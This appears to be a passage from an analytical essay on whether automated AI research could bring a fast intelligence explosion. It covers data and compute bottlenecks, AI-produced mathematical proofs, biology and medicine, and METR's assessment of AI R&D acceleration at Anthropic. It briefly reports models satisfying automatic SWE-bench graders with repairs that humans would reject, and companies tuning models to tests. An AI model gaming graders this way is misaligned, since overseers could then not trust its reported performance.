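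People still build many of these environments slowly. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that sells them, which describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs also builds environments, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the work depends on a small number of experts. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

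A million AI researchers working at the same speed as that engineer could build a million environments a week. It would be harder to make sure that the scores rewarded good work. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A model trained on such scores could get better at satisfying the grader without getting much better at repairing software.

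Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, also thinks that learning more efficiently won't help where there is no data to learn from. Programmers' actual work is on the internet, but for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He mainly uses the argument to explain why automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything, so it doesn't rule out a loop that improves AI research itself.

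But AI research also includes skills that few people have recorded, such as judging which ideas are promising or running a huge data centre. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to collect enough data, and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects many small delays like this to stretch an intelligence explosion by several years.

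The main reply is that AI can make its own data wherever answers are easier to check than to find. A model can write many maths problems, try to solve them and keep only the solutions that pass a check. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by practising in a simulated game. An AI company can also watch its own researchers at work, so it has better access to data on AI research than on most other jobs.

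Forethought accepts that making data this way has limits. Companies can now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than those experts, it has to create better examples itself, which takes a lot of thinking and therefore a lot of compute.

Current models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI researchers invented a replacement, they would have no similar material to learn from and might be worse at working with the new design than with the old one. They could write their own explanations and examples, but that would also take compute.

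Forethought expects these problems to slow each step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if three successive doublings of software efficiency would have taken 30, 27 and 24 days, and each takes 50% longer, they take 45, 40.5 and 36 days. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

This argument fails if the problems get worse with each generation. They might, because people will find it harder to write and check tasks for an AI that is much better than they are. Some AI research avoids this difficulty, since a company can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. But every such test uses experiment compute, and according to guesses reported by Transformer, AI companies already use around 20% of their compute to make data.

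## Research outside AI: mathematics, laboratory science and medicine

Most researchers outside AI are held up by something other than a shortage of chips. A mathematician waits for someone to check a proof, a biologist waits for cells to grow, and a doctor testing a drug waits for patients to get better or worse. A million excellent minds would therefore help some fields much more than others.

### Returns to intelligence

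Amodei suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, by asking how much a little more of it would add to a given task. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, and lists five things that can keep it low:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware can't be hurried much, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
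- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Constraints from people, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, which limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

He expects intelligence to make many of these limits avoidable in the long run. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals.

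Amodei, who has worked in biology, thinks the returns to intelligence are high in that field. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, and some could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.

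From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Repeated success is weaker evidence than it looks, because successful scientists also get the best laboratories and the most money.

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could advance 100 years in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are consistent, even though the second requires an average pace at least as high, because the first results take time to arrive. If a new kind of treatment needs four successive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months, it will take at least two years however many people work on it, but a large enough workforce with enough laboratories could finish thousands of treatments in that time.

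### A model with thought and equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a formula for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

g = α(C^γ × P^(1−γ))^λ × A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of technology and A is its level. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, at a rate that depends on β, which they set at 2.4.
- C is cognitive labour, and P is physical labour and equipment.
- γ is the weight on cognitive labour. They use 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in American data.
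- λ is the parallelisation exponent, here 0.75, and α is a constant.

Suppose cognitive labour suddenly grows a thousandfold while the laboratories, instruments and technicians stay the same.

1. C^0.7 grows by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126.
2. Raising this to the power of 0.75 gives about 38, so technology at first improves 38 times as fast as before.
3. The pace then falls as ideas get harder to find. If technology was growing by 1.25% a year, the first year brings about 25 years' worth of progress, but the first ten years bring only about 84.
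4. By the end of the decade, the pace is about three times what it was before the jump.

If research needed only thought, the same jump would produce about 133 years' worth of progress in the decade. The fixed stock of equipment therefore reduces progress by more than a third, which is surprisingly little.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect cognitive labour to keep growing, which would prevent much of the slowdown. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches total human effort. They allow that fitting a century of progress into a decade could require a 10,000-fold increase, and they think progress this fast is more likely than not.

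The formula largely assumes the answer, though, because it multiplies the two inputs, so enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.67 instead of 1, with the same 70% weight on thought, more thought alone could never raise total research effort above about 11 times today's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version suggested by Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the pace. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

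The value of 0.7 for γ is also an average across very different fields. In a field that spent 70% of its money on equipment and experiments, γ would be about 0.3, and a thousandfold increase in thought would speed up research less than fivefold at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fast fields can make up for slow ones in the average. They are right about the average, but a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself cure cancer.

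### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of mathematical results. The model that produced them began training on 28 August, less than six weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

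Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

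The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the right problem. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

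Checking can be fairly quick if people are willing to accept a proof they don't fully understand. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists accepted it about two weeks later. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

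Mathematicians build on one another's methods as well as their results. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his own work, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, also reports that unnamed researchers have verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude.

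The Yang–Mills proof is also unusually direct evidence of what more minds could add. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. But Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is far off. Extra mathematicians may help most where someone has already found a promising approach.

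They can also duplicate one another's work. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

### Answering questions and asking them

Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that better problem-solvers would bring Amodei's compressed century. He was a straight-A student but found that he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are training the same kind of student. The companies' tests reward correct answers to questions that people have already asked, and he fears this will produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

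Einstein, by contrast, began by assuming that everyone measures the same speed of light, which defied common sense. Wolf draws a comparison with the game of Go, and thinks inventing the game would be a greater achievement than mastering it (Fortune, 2025). In his original essay, he expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but he didn't think this would count as an Einstein-level breakthrough.

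Wolf agrees with Amodei that a few rare discoveries account for most scientific progress, and he also uses CRISPR as an example. It took about 25 years for scientists to realize that CRISPR could be used for gene editing. Amodei thinks a larger number of talented people would have realized this sooner. Wolf thinks the knowledge was there, but nobody asked whether CRISPR could do something entirely different. The delay fits both explanations, so the example can't settle the dispute.

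Wolf also wrote in 2025 that language models hadn't generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. This looks out of date after the mathematics of 2026, although most of that work solved problems that people had set. However, several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspected the model had posed certain questions in the October manuscripts itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae.

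OpenAI also claims that its model has disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a limit that researchers had long assumed on the speed of certain algorithms. If the proof holds, AI can overturn an accepted belief, at least where a proof can decide the matter. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). A new framework that helps with many problems would be closer to what Wolf is asking for than any single proof.

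The evidence is less favourable where answers are hard to check. An essay by cpwalker in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* gives several examples. Kosmos, an automated research system from 2025, was 85% accurate at analysing data but only 58% accurate at interpreting the combined results. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, solved four open problems, but the company judged only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to be meaningfully correct. Both systems are older than the models behind the autumn's results, so these figures may understate what AI can do now.

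The essay's explanation is that developers can easily reward a correct proof, but not the judgement that a strange result calls for a new theory. In February 2026, Amodei gave about a 5% chance that skills learned on checkable tasks won't fully carry over to tasks that are hard to check.

Wolf proposes testing whether a model asks the questions that led to a recent discovery it hasn't read about. This is difficult because models learn from almost everything people publish. Even if he is right and models can only answer questions, a million of them would still have plenty of open questions to work on.

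### Laboratory biology

Growing cells can take days or weeks, and animal experiments can take months. AI can greatly shorten the analysis that follows. According to cpwalker, Biomni, an AI agent from Stanford, took 20 minutes to finish a study of links between genes and disease that would typically take months. But people had to collect the genetic data before Biomni could analyze it.

Predictions can sometimes replace measurements. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. AlphaFold worked partly because laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures it learned from, and few areas of biology have such good data.

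When AI helps with a discovery, its contribution can be hard to separate from earlier laboratory work. Suppose biologists study an enzyme for several years and share their findings with an AI, which then works out what the enzyme does. The AI has added something useful, but nobody can tell from this case how fast it would have made the discovery without those years of human research.

### Medicine

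Clinical trials often take years. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay but thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work.

By a standard rule of thumb, a typical trial needs about 16 ÷ d² patients in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations between a drug and a placebo. That is about 1,600 patients per group for a weak drug (d = 0.1) and 64 for a strong one (d = 0.5). If AI researchers designed much more effective drugs, trials would therefore need fewer patients, even if regulators kept the same standards.

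Regulators also approve drugs faster when the benefits are large. COVID vaccines took nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. American regulators didn't meet to discuss one of the vaccines until almost a month after the company announced its trial results. This part of the delay had nothing to do with science, and may have been due to a requirement to give 15 days' public notice of the meeting.

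A smaller trial doesn't always finish sooner. If a treatment is supposed to prevent a disease over ten years, a trial with 64 patients still takes ten years. Researchers could shorten it if they found an early sign, such as a chemical in the blood, that reliably predicted the outcome. Amodei considers such signs especially important for drugs against ageing. But to confirm that a sign is reliable, researchers have to follow patients long enough to see the real outcome.

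### Has discovery sped up?

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs that AI had already accelerated discovery. Their METR note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), gathers public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. For each record they asked whether the rate of discovery had changed, with January 2026 as the most likely turning point. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

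The clearest change was in computer security:

| Software | Security flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Many of the extra flaws may not matter much. Of the 36 in cURL, 22 were low severity. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws disclosed rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, but the number attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. Attackers may also take months to start using a new flaw.

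METR found that mathematics research had probably sped up, but had trouble measuring the change. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers online in July, about twice the monthly average for 2025. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers didn't seem to contain more results than before and that mathematicians' theorems had no fewer errors than in 2022. AI solved three problems from well-known older lists in 2026, but the lists are too short to show much of a trend.

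Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithms. They looked at seven records, including the competition to train NanoGPT quickly, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the best proven limit on how the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently.

The record exponent for matrix multiplication, which fell only from 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024, may already be out of date. In November OpenAI claimed a proof that the true value is exactly 2.25. If the proof is right, this step is almost 30 times as large as all the earlier progress since 1990. It might not make real programs faster, because a method that is faster for enormous matrices can be slower for the sizes people use.

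Cunningham and Rush suggest several reasons why security research might have sped up more than algorithm research. People may have spent more on AI to look for security flaws, or the work may suit AI better. AI companies may also be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, in which case the public records would miss the discoveries that matter most for self-improvement.

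## What the records of AI companies show so far

AI companies know much more about their own progress than the public does. In 2026, Anthropic let METR look at its records. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff tried to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November 2026. Most of the assessment team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The team was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

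### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR the test scores of unreleased models, as well as figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

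The unreleased models matter because public releases lag behind what a company already uses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. Including them makes it harder to argue that Anthropic made one big leap with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, as someone who looked only at public models could. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9 times.

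METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This implies that they previously rose by about 15 points a year.

This was more than many experts expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. METR also considered a clear acceleration surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Doubling the pace despite this would have required some other input to grow a great deal.

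### How firm the estimate is

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of which models to include and assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

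When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways with Claude's help. One version that fits quite well has a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The difference between a jump and a faster trend matters mainly for forecasts. For example, if Anthropic gained 29 points in a year instead of 15, and the extra 14 were a one-time jump, it would gain 15 the next year, for a two-year total of 44. If the faster pace continued instead, the total would be 58. METR thinks the newest internal models make a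 lasting change more plausible than a jump alone, and dprkay's version also includes a lasting speedup.

A doubling on tests might also mean a much smaller improvement in the work that matters for research, because AECI mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* how publicly available models performed on a wider range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new ways to test AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

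Choosing a research direction is probably more like those two tasks than like repairing a program. The results concern public models and a different kind of work, so they don't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. But they are a reason not to assume that everything a researcher does has improved twice as fast.

METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further by the end of the assessment, and AI was still taking over more research tasks. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of AI.

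Readers can't settle these questions from the published data, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR admits that this is far from ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He shared many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

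McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but the redactions also hide much of the evidence on bottlenecks needed to judge whether the supply of chips will slow recursive self-improvement.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

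So far AI has mostly sped up research by assisting people. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but researchers described early signs that it might soon.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

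These polls are weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and probably few of them could say how long their work would have taken without AI. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier company survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and many of the extra ones may test weaker ideas.

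The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the company's software per day as in 2024. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) uses the same figure to argue that researchers became more than twice as productive, assuming that each line of code is as good as before.

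The gain in research would be smaller than the gain in code. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in research and all the other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, for instance, the true gain would be smaller.

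### Tadepalli's objection about compute

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, which would be the simplest hardware explanation. Faster growth in compute for experiments is still a possible cause, and researchers may have needed that compute as AI helped them try more ideas.

Tadepalli raised this problem in a reply on 28 November, arguing that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if research compute grew along with the help from AI.

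The exact share depends on how much each input grew, which Anthropic hasn't published. The following example uses made-up growth figures and the version of the labour-compute formula that weights labour at 0.55 and experiment compute at 0.45. Suppose both inputs are twice as large as they would have been at their old growth rates.

1. Twice as much labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.
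2. Twice as much experiment compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37.
3. Together they double the pace. Measured in doublings, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%.
4. If AI supplied 80% of the growth in labour and hiring supplied the rest, AI's share of the whole acceleration is 0.8 × 55%, or 44%.

If experiment compute had stayed on its old trend instead, all of the acceleration would have come from labour, and AI's share would be 80%. The lower share requires experiment compute to have grown faster than its old trend, because growth on that trend was already part of the old pace.

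The answer also depends on what "share" means when each input increases the other's effect. In the example, removing the AI but keeping the extra chips would reduce the pace from 2 to about 1.47, which would remove 53% of the gain. Adding the AI without the extra chips would raise the pace from 1 to only about 1.36, or 36% of the gain. Someone could therefore use the same facts to say that AI caused either just over half of the acceleration or just over a third.

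METR may have taken some of this into account, since it saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. But it calls its 80% figure a guess, and there is too little public evidence to choose between that guess and a share below half. We would most like to know how much experiment compute each researcher used before and after October 2025.

### Earlier measurements and other companies

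In August, before METR finished its work, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined both the public and private versions. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought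 they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. A system card describes how a developer tested a model before release. Anthropic's estimate is compatible with METR's because it only gives a minimum.

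Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported a rise from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The index doesn't measure research speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work, research might be much faster or hardly faster, depending on whether that quarter was delaying the rest. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. It probably started with the tasks that were easiest to hand over, so a trend from the first 26% may not continue through the last 26%.

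OpenAI's internal data look less impressive, at least in Ramez Naam's reading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with a chart of the length of research tasks OpenAI's models can complete with an 80% success rate. It finds that this length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend predicted. The tasks came from the company's actual work and are often messier than test questions.

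Naam's comparison is useful because the research that matters for a self-improvement loop happens on real projects. But four months is a short time, and staff choose which tasks they give to AI. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, success rates could stay flat. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

| What it measures | Who measured it | Result |
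|---|---|---|
| Speedup of research, August 2026 | Anthropic | Less than 2 times in public, just below 2 in private |
| One of Anthropic's main indicators, August | METR, from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 times |
| Speedup in the Opus 5.5 system card, September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times |
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 times |
| AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models | Less than 1% in February, 26% in August |
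| Length of real research tasks at 80% success | OpenAI, compared with forecasts by Naam | Much slower growth than forecast from June to October |

The first four results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they all rely on data from Anthropic. For example, if Anthropic's scores before October 2025 were unusually low, METR's estimate and some of Anthropic's own could be too high. A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be a much better check than another analysis of Anthropic's scores.

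### What this says about a limit set by chips

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up while its training compute kept growing at roughly the usual rate. This means that its software progress probably sped up by more than a factor of two.

Suppose larger training runs and better software each contributed half of the old gain of 15 points a year. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, it would still add about 7.5 points a year. Software would then have to supply the other 21.5 of the new total of 29, almost three times as much as before. If the company stopped adding chips and software kept improving at that pace, its models would still gain 21.5 points a year, which is slower than the current pace but about 1.4 times the old one.

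This calculation lends some support to the view that better software can keep AI improving even with a fixed stock of chips. But it assumes that software would improve just as fast without more compute for experiments, which is the main point in dispute. It also assumes an even split between compute and software.

A threefold rise in software progress also doesn't show how strong the compute bottleneck is. If experiment compute had stayed on trend, then under the labour-compute formula that rise would take about seven times as much useful research labour if thinking replaces experiments fairly easily (σ = 1), about 12 times as much with the moderate bottleneck that Tom Davidson considers possible (ρ = −0.2), and about 42 times as much with a severe one (ρ = −0.5). The poll result of 12 matches the moderate case, but the poll is much too rough to establish that the bottleneck is moderate.

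The next doubling, to six times the old pace of software progress, would take about 26 times as much labour in the first case and 100 times in the second. It would be impossible in the third, which caps the pace at four times the old one. So if software progress at Anthropic doubled again while experiment compute stayed close to its old trend, it would be hard to defend the idea of a severe bottleneck. If the company's AI kept getting better but progress stopped accelerating, a shortage of experiments would be one of the likelier explanations.

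METR didn't see evidence that a lack of training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct published judgement on the hardware argument from anyone who has seen a leading company's data. But METR isn't confident in this judgement, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

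The judgement also covers a year in which Anthropic will presumably get many more chips, so it is weak evidence of how far the loop could go without them. If the hardware argument is right, progress should also continue while the supply of chips grows.

The same problem applies to the claim that the loop already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop assumes that staff and chips stay fixed. Anthropic kept adding both while its pace doubled, so the doubling can't show whether the loop meets that condition.

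No leading company has tried to speed up its research with better AI while keeping its stock of chips fixed for long, and none has an obvious commercial reason to. A company could adapt Epoch AI's proposed trial of different compute budgets by freezing the experiment compute of a few research teams for six months while giving them better and better AI. If those teams kept up with the others, the result would be much stronger evidence against a compute bottleneck than anything published so far.
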